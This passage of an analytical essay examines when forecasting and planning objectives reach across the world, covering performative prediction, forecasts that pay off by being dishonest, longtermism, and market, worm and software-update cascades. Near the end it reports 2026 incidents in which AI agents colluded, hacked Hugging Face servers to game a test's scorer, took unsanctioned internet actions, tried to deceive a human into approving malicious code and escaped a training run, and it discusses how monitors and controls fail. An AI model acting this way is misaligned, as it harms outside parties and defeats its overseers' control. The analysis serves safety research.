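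Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition under which retraining converges. Let ε be the most that the data distribution can move when θ changes by one unit. Let γ be the least curvature of the error as a function of θ, and let β limit how fast the slope of that function can change when the data or θ change. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. It is exactly 1 for the queue that never settles and 0.5 for the one that converges.

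*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the condition on how people react. It proves that any learning algorithm converges to stability if its average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Under some reactions, such as the one with a jump, no single model is stable, so the definition of stability in this result has to allow for a mixture of models.

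### Adding time

An invented example shows how the horizon can matter. Suppose a town council forecasts the number of visitors to the high street, in hundreds a day. If nobody acted on the forecast, the number would average 10. But café owners, market traders and the bus company plan around it, so each extra hundred in the forecast brings in ε hundred more visitors. The outcome averages 10 + ε·F, where F is the forecast. A self-consistent forecast must equal the outcome it causes, so F = 10 + εF, which gives

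F = 10/(1−ε).

Traders need time to respond. Let *h* be the time between the forecast and the outcome, and suppose that

ε(h) = 0.5 · (1 − e^(−h/τ)),

where τ is the time in which people make about 63 per cent of their eventual response.

| Horizon *h* | Strength of response ε | Outcome if the council forecasts 10 | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1τ | 0.05 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| τ | 0.32 | 13.2 | 14.6 |
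| 5τ | 0.50 | 15.0 | 19.9 |

If τ is a year, a council that ignores the response is wrong by about 50 visitors a day in a five-week forecast and by about 500 in a five-year forecast. If the forecast instead deterred visitors just as strongly, the self-consistent forecast would fall towards 6.7 as the horizon grew. The table illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it, because the formula assumes that the response builds up over time.

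*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies gradual responses of this kind. In its framework, the next distribution of the data depends on both the current one and the model in use. In one case, the population moves a fixed share δ of the remaining distance to its full response each round. With δ = 0.1, it has moved 10 per cent of the way after one round, 65 per cent after ten and more than 99 per cent after fifty. This is the step-by-step version of the curve in the visitor example. In another case, some groups hear about changes late and are still reacting to older models.

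Slow responses can make retraining fail even when the first response looks harmless. In an example by Brown and colleagues, each outcome equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the forecast. With ε = 0.6, raising the forecast by one unit adds 0.6 to the next outcome. If the forecast stays at the higher level, part of each increase carries over to the next round, and the total effect approaches 0.6/(1−0.6), or 1.5. Retraining after every round makes each change in the forecast 20 per cent larger than the last, so the forecast never settles. Retraining converges only if ε is below 0.5, whereas without the carry-over it would converge for any ε below 1.

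For settings where a population responds slowly to forecasts, the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes an objective that scores a model by its long-term error if the forecaster keeps using it. This gives the forecaster a reason to consider how the model will eventually change the population. A forecaster scored only on the next round has less reason to do so, because most of the population's response happens after the scoring.

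### Measuring the power to steer

How much a forecaster can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = sup over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is person *u*'s current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*, and "dist" is a chosen measure of the difference. "Sup" means the largest value that the available actions can achieve or approach. Suppose the data are daily viewing times, and the most effective change to a video site's recommendations would add 20 minutes for half its viewers and nothing for the rest. The site's performative power over viewing time is then 10 minutes.

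Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain from steering. A firm without this power can only learn from the data as they are. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, and personalised predictions increase that power. Two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none, because users can switch.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a 2024 online experiment that measured this effect in search engines. It used a browser extension to change the order of search results, and consistently moving the top result down diverted up to 66 per cent of its traffic. From this, they estimate that Google could influence about 30 per cent of a shopping-comparison site's total traffic. The estimate assumes that 80 per cent of the site's visitors come from Google, and that 70 per cent of those come when the site is among the top two results. It also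 reduces the 66 per cent by a fifth, because the second position matters less.

### Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy

A firm that earns money from accurate predictions gains when people become easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video site could favour creators who make consistent videos simply because doing so would let it predict their audiences more reliably.

The same problem affects the usual way of rewarding forecasters for honesty. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting its true beliefs, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work relies on it. One proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative of the loss that developers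 commonly use to train language models.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens when a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. They have in mind an "oracle AI", a proposed kind of system that only makes predictions and pursues no goals of its own. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public.

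In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes *p*, the true probability becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). An honest forecast must match the true probability, which happens only at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Suppose the newspaper scores forecasts with the quadratic rule, which takes twice the probability given to the actual outcome and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent then both have an expected score of 0.82, while 60 per cent scores 0.52. But the AI gets the highest expected score, 0.89, by announcing that a run is certain. The true probability then becomes 94.6 per cent, so the forecast is dishonest and harms the bank by making a run very likely.

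Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is common. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast is honest and a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. They also prove limits on how large the error can be. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, if raising the forecast by ten percentage points can change the true probability by at most one point, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most five points. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

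For forecasts with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as its designer wants if the forecast's influence has a known limit. However, the rewards then have to vary enormously. A human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, but only a few cents when it is near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also studies two outcomes, in a model that includes audits, and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

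Another approach is to change how the forecaster learns. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest adjusting each forecast to fit the response to the previous one, while treating that response as fixed. When this training converges, it leads to honest forecasts, and it doesn't reward the forecaster for choosing one honest forecast over another. Which honest forecast it reaches depends on where training starts. In the bank example, an AI that starts at 50 per cent moves down to 10, while one that starts at 70 moves up to 90. Both final forecasts are honest, but the second leaves the bank likely to fail.

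These results assume that the forecaster can correctly predict how people will respond and chooses its forecast to maximise its score. It therefore meets the condition in step 4 of the argument, that the planner can foresee distant influences and use them. A system that only fits past data may never learn that its forecasts could steer outcomes.

### How much forecasts change in practice

Many forecasts probably have little effect. In one experiment on public opinion, researchers told people in a national sample either how much support a policy had in the polls or how likely it was to pass. Low poll figures reduced people's own support for the policy, but high figures did not increase it, and the probabilities had no detectable effect.

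Self-defeating forecasts are hard to measure because a useful warning can look like a mistake. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public-health measures. If the measures work, fewer people fall ill than predicted. To tell a successful warning from an ordinary error, researchers need to know what would have happened without the forecast.

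The number of people who act on a forecast can matter more than its horizon. In the visitor example, if only one trader in a hundred acts on the five-year forecast, ε falls from 0.50 to about 0.005, and the self-consistent forecast is 10.05. A five-week forecast that every trader acts on has a self-consistent value of 10.5, so it changes the outcome about ten times as much. If a navigation service used by millions of drivers forecasts a clear road, they can fill that road within minutes. A short horizon limits a forecaster's influence only if people need longer than that to react.

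## When effects fade and when they lock in

If the bakery runs out of bread one Saturday, some customers go elsewhere for a week or two. Ten years later, nobody could find the effect in the accounts. The effects of most actions seem to fade in this way, which philosophers call washing out. Washing out is the main objection to step 3 of the argument, the claim that enough distant influences stay large. A longer horizon adds causal paths, but it adds little to the material footprint if most effects have shrunk to almost nothing by the time anyone judges the goal.

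The objection treats two claims as one. The first, about reach, is that today's actions have only small effects in the distant future. The second, about the footprint, is that a late outcome depends on little of today's detail. The second follows if the first holds for every possible change to today's world, including many changes at once. If no such change would shift the takings in year ten by more than one per cent, nothing about today is in their material footprint. But the inference fails if even one kind of change lasts, or if two changes that would each fade alone last when they happen together.

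### One stable state

Suppose the bakery keeps 90 per cent of its regular customers each month and gains 20 new ones. The number settles at 200, because at that point 20 people leave and 20 arrive each month. If a bad batch of bread drives away 100 regulars, the shortfall is 90 after one month and 81 after two. After fifty months it is 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a customer. The bakery also has about 200 regulars after fifty months whether it starts with none or with 400.

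The number of regulars in month fifty still depends on many things, but most of them happen in the later months. About 90 per cent of those regulars arrived in the previous 22 months, so a manager who cares only about month fifty can wait before trying to attract them. Lasting changes to the rates also matter. If a better recipe permanently raises the share of regulars who stay each month from 90 to 95 per cent, the number of regulars eventually doubles to 400.

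Fading matters less when a goal is based on total results over the whole period. The bakery loses about 1,000 monthly customers because of the bad batch, counting each lost regular once for every month they stay away. That loss is 10 per cent of the total over fifty months and 1 per cent of the total over five hundred.

### Two stable states

Now suppose that people visit the high street only if more than 50 per cent of its shops are open. The gap between the share of open shops and 50 per cent grows by half each year, until every shop is open or every shop is closed. If 51 per cent are open at the start, the gap in percentage points is 1, then 1.5, then 2.25 and so on, and every shop is open after ten years. If 49 per cent are open at the start, every shop is closed after ten years.

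Although a difference of two percentage points decides the outcome near the boundary, a much larger change further from it may have no lasting effect. If 90 per cent of the shops are open and a fire closes a third of them, 60 per cent remain open. Within four years the street fills up again and is as it would have been without the fire.

A longer horizon can therefore narrow the material footprint, although the possible footprint stays as wide as ever. This year, the bakery's takings depend a little on each neighbouring shop, because each brings in some passers-by. In year ten, they depend on which side of the boundary the street started on, and on any later shock large enough to push it across. No single shop matters if the street starts at 90 per cent, but one tenant may decide the outcome if it starts at 50 per cent.

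The street is also easier to steer than the weather because the manager knows that an extra open shop can only help. He doesn't need to predict the whole decade, but he would need to know roughly where the boundary is to judge whether helping one tenant is worth the money.

### Ripples on a pond

Most moral theories judge actions at least partly by their consequences, and nobody can foresee most of those, so philosophers have debated whether effects fade. In 1903, G. E. Moore suggested that our ignorance may not matter much, because events depend more and more over time on circumstances that would have been the same whatever the person did. On this view, an action's effects shrink to trifling changes spread over a wide area. In 1973, J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond. *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future* (Norcross, 1990) quotes Smart's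 explanation that he needed to assume effects fade because people usually don't know what the remote consequences will be.

In 2000, James Lenman argued against the assumption that an action's effects fade with time, using a story about a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC. The bandit spares a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing her seemed kind, but Hitler would never have existed if the bandit had killed her. Lenman concluded that people are clueless about whether their actions do more good than harm overall.

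In *Cluelessness*, Greaves extends the point to trivial actions. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then an effect of stopping to help, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

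Greaves also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average. With four times as many effects, the average distance doubles.

These effects cancel in expectation, however. A person at the roadside has no more reason to expect the better child from helping than the worse one. If both possibilities are equally likely, the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the expected value of helping. Lenman objected that treating possibilities as equally likely can produce contradictions. Someone taking a book from an unfamiliar shelf could give red a probability of one half by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or one tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves thinks assuming equal likelihood is much less troublesome, at least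 where the possibilities mirror each other as they do at the roadside. She accepts that a harder kind of cluelessness remains where there are reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them.

Helping the old lady, like opening the bakery door a minute later, may change the distant future greatly, but no one can foresee in what direction. So although Moore and Smart were probably wrong about what actions change, a planner deciding whether to help her can still ignore nearly all of those changes.

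Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, defends a version of Moore's view. If some events are genuinely random, an action leaves open a very large set of futures rather than leading to just one. Shiller argues that the sets left open by two ordinary actions resemble each other, as two large random samples from the same population do. The bandit's choice affected whether Hitler himself could be born, but may hardly have changed the probability of someone like him. Similarly, moving the three of diamonds to the top of a deck makes no difference to the next draw if someone shuffles the deck first.

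The argument depends on real randomness in the laws of nature, which Shiller says is plausible but unproven. It is most convincing for broad features of the future, which are easier to predict than the details, as with average weather. It also applies only to changes that a shuffle can undo, and shuffling can't bring back the three of diamonds if someone has removed it from the deck.

### Attractor states

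Changes of that kind are central to longtermism, the view that people today should be particularly concerned with how well the distant future goes. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), Greaves and MacAskill regard washing out as the most serious objection to their version of the view. They mean that an action's expected effects wash out, since they agree that the actual effects of even trivial actions last. They accept the objection for decisions such as whether to click one's fingers, but argue that some options avoid it.

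They look for attractor states, sets of conditions that tend to persist for an extremely long time once the world enters them. An action can have lasting expected effects if the world has not yet settled into one of several such states, will probably do so in the foreseeable future, and would be much better off in some than in others. The action then only has to change the probabilities of reaching each state, as in the smaller case of the high street near its boundary.

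Human extinction is the clearest example of an effect that locks in. Greaves and MacAskill also suggest that a world government might last indefinitely, because it would have no rival states and could use surveillance to prevent revolts. In the 2021 version of their paper, they call these conditions "persistent states" and add control by a superintelligent AI system, which could copy itself and would not age.

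The same version estimates the value of preventing extinction, using the example of the Spaceguard Survey, a NASA search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. The survey had cost $71 million by 2012, and Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $100 reduced the probability of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If 10²⁴ people can be expected to live in the future, that is equivalent to saving 500 million lives. If the number is only 10¹⁴, it is equivalent to saving 0.05 lives, still twice the 0.025 lives that $100 saves through bednets against malaria. Further asteroid detection would be less effective, and with 10¹⁴ future people, $100 would save only 0.00003 lives, far fewer than bednets. The effect of preventing extinction does not fade in either case, but whether it outweighs the near-term alternative depends on how many people can be expected to live in the future.

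*Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, an online essay, points out that a planner can sometimes steer towards an attractor state without forecasting the distant future. If the world could enter the state soon, the planner needs only to predict the next few years and to know that the state would last. This makes step 4 of the argument, which requires a planner to foresee distant influences and use them, easier to satisfy than it first appears.

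### How long a state lasts

Few states last for ever. A later disaster could destroy a civilisation that an earlier effort had saved. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, calls such events exogenous nullifying events and includes their rate in a model. If they occur at a constant rate *r* per year, the probability that an effect survives *t* years is e^(−rt). Such effects fade in the same way that the bakery loses its regulars, but much more slowly.

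The model compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent a catastrophe would raise the chance of human survival only minutely, but that gain might last while civilisation spread into space and grew. On Tarsney's deliberately cautious figures, preventing catastrophe is better if *r* is below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event in 7,400 years. At that rate, 87 per cent of the expected effect remains after a thousand years and 26 per cent after ten thousand.

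Nobody knows the true rate. The most pessimistic published estimate Tarsney found, a 50 per cent chance that humanity does not survive the century, implies a risk of 0.69 per cent a year. That is about 50 times the break-even rate, though today's risks may not continue. Uncertainty about *r* raises the expected long-term effect. If *r* is certainly 0.01, almost none of the effect is left after a thousand years, but if there is a 1 per cent chance that *r* is 0, about 1 per cent of the expected effect remains, nearly all of it from that unlikely case. Tarsney therefore finds that the case for longtermism may depend on being willing to base decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

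Some effects last without being important. Tarsney's example is a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which could stay there for a million years. It is within the reach of whoever buried it but outside the footprint of almost any goal. Other effects last even though the system never settles into a stable state. Suppose a society's moral values get better or worse by one step at random in each period. Improving them by one step today raises their expected level by one step at every later time. But after 10,000 periods, random changes will typically have moved them by about 100 steps, so the improvement is small by comparison.

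### How common lasting effects are

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that cases like the asteroid survey may exist but argues that they are rare. One reason is what he calls rapid diminution, in which the probability of a long-term effect falls quickly as its size increases. For example, if the possible effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the probability of saving more than fifty is below one in a million.

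The expected number of lives saved depends heavily on how fast the probabilities fall as the number of lives rises. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10 chance of saving ten lives, a 1 in 100 chance of saving a hundred, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, so the total grows without limit as the list continues. If the probabilities of the same outcomes are instead 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and so on, the whole list adds up to only about 0.11 lives.

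Thorstad also uses the term "washing out", but he means that possible good and bad effects cancel in expectation. For example, Rome's destruction of Carthage shaped the modern world, but it is still hard to say whether the result was better or worse. His third reason is that people are unaware of most of their options. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days might improve the course of history, but no donor could identify which children or which days. This reason applies less to a more capable planner, which could consider many more options.

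One reply in the online discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* is that Thorstad's argument concerns most options, whereas the case for longtermism needs only one very good option, such as asteroid defence. Both points can be true. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view and leave open how widely it applies. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further than Thorstad and denies that anyone can justifiably believe an available action will noticeably improve the world over the next billion years or more. This objection hardly affects the bakery, because a goal with a horizon of ten or fifty years can depend on far less durable states.

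### Cities after bombing

Thorstad supports his case with historical studies of whether large shocks had lasting effects. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) used the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War to test theories of why cities differ in size. If growth is random, a bombed city should stay smaller than it would have been. If cities grow because people and firms attract more people and firms, a large enough loss could leave a city permanently smaller. If size depends mainly on lasting features of the location, such as a good harbour, the city should recover.

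Davis and Weinstein found that even large temporary shocks had no long-run effect on city size. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, city populations took about two decades to return to their pre-war trends. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Davis and Weinstein arrived at a mixed theory from data on Japanese regions going back to the Stone Age. In this theory, location determines where people concentrate, and the advantages of size help determine how strongly.

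Miguel and Roland (2011) compared heavily and lightly bombed areas of Vietnam and, as Thorstad reports, found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption decades later. But not every place recovers. Broadstreet describes a 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, which found that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, while East German cities did not.

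Such comparisons can miss effects that every part of a country shares. If a war makes a whole country poorer, the bombed and unbombed areas may look equally poor. Thorstad himself notes that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki ended a major war. The studies are good evidence that local damage fades, but they provide little evidence about lasting changes to a whole country or the world.

The slave trade may have had longer-lasting effects. In 2008, Nathan Nunn found that the parts of Africa that lost the most people to it are poorer today, and in 2011 he and Leonard Wantchekon found less trust there. Thorstad warns that findings of this kind are few and disputed. He also points out that the trade's immediate effects, the death and enslavement of millions of people, were comparable in importance to any later ones.

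Morgan Kelly's 2019 criticism of persistence studies is that neighbouring places tend to be alike for many reasons, so they do not provide independent evidence. Suppose a study treats 100 regions as independent, but they form ten groups of ten identical neighbours. The study has only ten independent observations, so its margin of error should be about 3.2 times as large. A result that seemed to be four standard errors from zero, and so very unlikely to be chance, is only about 1.3 standard errors away. The criticism weakens the evidence for persistence, but it does not show that the effects faded.

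### What makes an effect last

Whether an effect fades or lasts depends largely on feedback. After a city loses people, its harbour and roads still make it a useful place to live and trade, so people return and the loss shrinks. After a high street loses too many shops, fewer people visit, more shops close, and the loss grows. The same street can recover if enough shops remain, so a planner cannot tell whether an influence will fade or last without knowing the state of the system.

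For an effect to fade, it must also be reversible. If the bakery loses its customers, it can win them back with better bread, but if the owner sells the building and a developer turns it into flats, better trade on the high street will not reopen the shop. Many changes can be reversed only with money or effort, and they last when nobody has enough reason to spend it.

Local effects are more likely to fade than global ones because recovery often depends on help from outside. A bombed city can draw people and materials from the rest of the country, and a poor country can borrow or trade. A world government would have no foreign rivals to force it to change, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to start again. A local effect can still last, though, if nobody outside has a reason to reverse it.

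Step 3 is therefore most plausible as a claim about the few influences that decide which lasting state the world enters, not about distant influences in general. A long-horizon planner then has fewer influences to watch, but more to gain from controlling them. The planner also has a reason to act early. While half the shops on the high street are still open, the bakery manager may be able to save the street by persuading one tenant to stay. Once the street is empty, he would have to reopen more than half the shops.

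## Short-horizon objectives that reach across the world

An objective that ends within minutes can still have a wide causal footprint if its inputs already include news from around the world, if it acts on a fast, tightly connected system, if the outcome it counts is worldwide, or if a great many copies of the same program act at once. Step 6 of the argument, that a short-horizon goal gives a planner no reason to steer more of the world, is therefore less convincing where connections are fast. It is nearly right for a bakery's takings today, because few distant events can affect them before closing time.

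### Prices that collect the world's news

Suppose a currency trader cares only about the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar one minute from now. In that minute, the rate can respond to an interest-rate decision in Washington, an election result or a report of fighting near an oilfield. Traders around the world place orders as soon as they read the news, so each event can affect the rate in only one or two causal steps.

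On 6 May 2010, for example, prices on American markets depended on events in Europe. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, blames the day's nervous trading largely on worsening European economic news. By 2 p.m., the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, was down 1.8 per cent, according to preliminary figures from the two US market regulators (SEC and CFTC, 2010).

A small trader can't change the news from Europe, so most of this footprint is outside the trader's reach. But the trader could publish a false report. If the report moves the exchange rate by 0.1 per cent for a minute, a position of £10 million gains £10,000. Once someone denies the report, the rate goes back to where it was, so a trader who has to hold the position for a year gains nothing from it. In this case the shorter horizon gives the stronger reason to interfere.

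### A fast and tightly connected market

That same afternoon, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of what followed.

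The program started at 2:32. At first, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. But these traders and other middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, or 8 per cent of the order, so they soon had to resell contracts. Each resale added to the trading volume, and under the 9 per cent rule, doubling the volume doubled the speed at which the program sold. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges.

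By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The futures exchange's safety system stopped trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover, but many shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, more than 98 per cent of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 prices. By 3:08, 36 minutes after the program started, most prices were back to normal.

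*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) explains that the order took a few minutes to affect the whole futures market, and the fall in prices took a few more to reach shares. Many firms stopped trading shares because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real.

The fund company only needed to sell its contracts and had no reason to disturb the shares of hundreds of other companies. The crash is therefore evidence that a short task can have wide effects. It also shows that a planner who wanted low prices at 2:45 and foresaw how other traders would react would have had a reason to place such an order.

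### Counting computers worldwide

Some objectives have a worldwide footprint by definition. If the goal is to get as many people as possible to watch a video in the next hour, the footprint includes every possible viewer, although a planner can usually influence few of them in time. Ten minutes was enough for the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, to change the worldwide total of infected computers.

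*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes the outbreak of 25 January 2003. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet. It reached at least 75,000 machines, with 43 per cent of the recorded addresses in the United States and 12 per cent in South Korea. The worm overloaded networks and disabled database servers, although it carried no instructions to do damage. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and the outbreak interfered with elections.

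An earlier worm, Code Red, also scanned the internet at random for machines, but its numbers doubled only every 37 minutes. Growing from one machine to 75,000 requires just over 16 doublings, which would take 2.3 minutes at Slammer's initial speed and about ten hours at Code Red's. Both worms slowed down as they ran out of new machines, and Slammer also ran short of network capacity. If each had started from one machine, a ten-minute deadline would have stopped Code Red before it doubled even once but would hardly have limited Slammer.

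Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. By then the worm had infected nearly every machine it could, and Moore and colleagues conclude that only automatic defences can limit a worm this fast.

### One update on millions of machines

A negligible action can have a large effect when many copies of a program take it at once. If 100,000 bakeries use the same ordering program and each copy orders an extra ten kilograms of flour for tomorrow, demand at the mills rises by 1,000 tonnes. No single order would matter to the mills, and none of the copies needs a goal about the flour market.

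On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small update to collect data on possible new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the company's checking software let through a faulty file, which made computers crash. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million machines. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments. Repairs took much longer than the release, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident*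 (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the affected software was back online ten days later.

If the bakery's till had run this software, that day's sales could have depended on a file that a distant company released before the shop opened. More things can therefore affect a single day's sales than it first seemed, although most of the additional ones matter only on rare days.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, and promised to do the same with updates of this kind. If the first stage had covered 1 per cent of the machines and the company had noticed the crashes before starting the second, the fault would have hit 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. But CrowdStrike designed these updates to respond quickly to new threats, and every stage delays protection for the machines updated last. A company judged only on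 how fast it responds has little reason to accept that delay.

### AI agents seeking a passing score

Two incidents in July 2026 test step 6 more directly than the CrowdStrike update, whose wider effects nobody wanted. Step 6 is about a planner's reasons, and in these incidents AI agents acted on outside systems to succeed at a short task.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact on 8 July and the following days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began on 11 July and died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

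Flaws in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and those agents looked for another way to pass. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were after benchmark material such as reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. On either account, the company's servers were useful to the agents only as a means to a score in a test that would end within days.

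Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to users of two other services. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with about two and a half days of activity inside its systems. It said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

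The agents probably did not need the attack even for their own purpose. They had already worked out answers by illegitimate means, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never added such a check, so the answers would have passed. The footprint of the score was therefore smaller than the agents believed. Because a planner acts on its beliefs about the footprint, a mistaken belief can give it a reason to reach further than its objective requires.

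However, the incident isn't a clean test of step 6. Some agents ran experiments that put their own scores at risk to gain information for the group. An agent concerned only with its own score might do this if it thought that score was lost without the group's help. But the behaviour also fits a wider aim, such as the group's success, and that aim may have outlasted the agent's own task.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents from seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used material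 that an earlier agent had left behind.

The agents' aim was again to complete the task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI discovered the incident three days after the first of these actions and contained it within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

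AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Errors in the instructions also led some agents to believe no permitted solution existed, but others broke the rules even when they had what they needed. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood they were dealing with real people. If an agent thought the whole internet was part of the exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence of a willingness to harm outsiders, but it still shows that a short task can lead an agent to outside systems.

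### Deadlines and connections

An agent can benefit from acting on an outside system only if the effects get back to it before the deadline. If one exchange with a distant server takes a tenth of a second, a ten-minute deadline leaves time for 6,000 exchanges in a row, and a one-minute deadline for 600. A deadline too short for even one exchange would also rule out most useful work. How well an agent is confined therefore depends on the speed and openness of its connections as well as on the deadline. A designer can also try to ensure that nothing outside the task can raise the score.

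A single slow step can make a path too slow to serve a short-horizon objective. In the AISI case, the malicious code could not enter the software project until a person approved it. If every change to an outside system needed a two-day review, an agent whose objective ended tomorrow would gain nothing from requesting a change, but it would still have a reason to look for a way around the review.

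An automatic control can intervene when something unusual happens, without slowing every transaction. After the flash crash, US regulators approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. AISI now plans to limit internet access more tightly and use monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Such controls have to work at the speed of the system they protect, and people often react too slowly. California claims in an undecided lawsuit that after OpenAI detected another agent's escape in September 2026, the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened.

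Designers can also misjudge which connections are open, or how much an open one matters. AISI knew that its agents could use the internet but did not expect them to target people. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, but Axios reports that more than a month before the attack, an internal team had seen one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. An alert in late June led staff to the same board, but they decided the test did not need to stop. The relevant connections are those a capable agent can find, which may include more than its designers identified.

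### Slow routes that a deadline still excludes

A defender of step 6 can reply that a short deadline still rules out every route with a slow step that the planner cannot speed up. Factories take years to build, laws take months to pass, and importers need up to a decade to respond fully to a tariff. A planner whose goal ends on Friday has no use for any of these, nor for investing money until it can buy a rival, training a successor, or behaving well for a year to win a more powerful position. This last route matters most for AI safety, because patient deception is harder to notice than a break-in.

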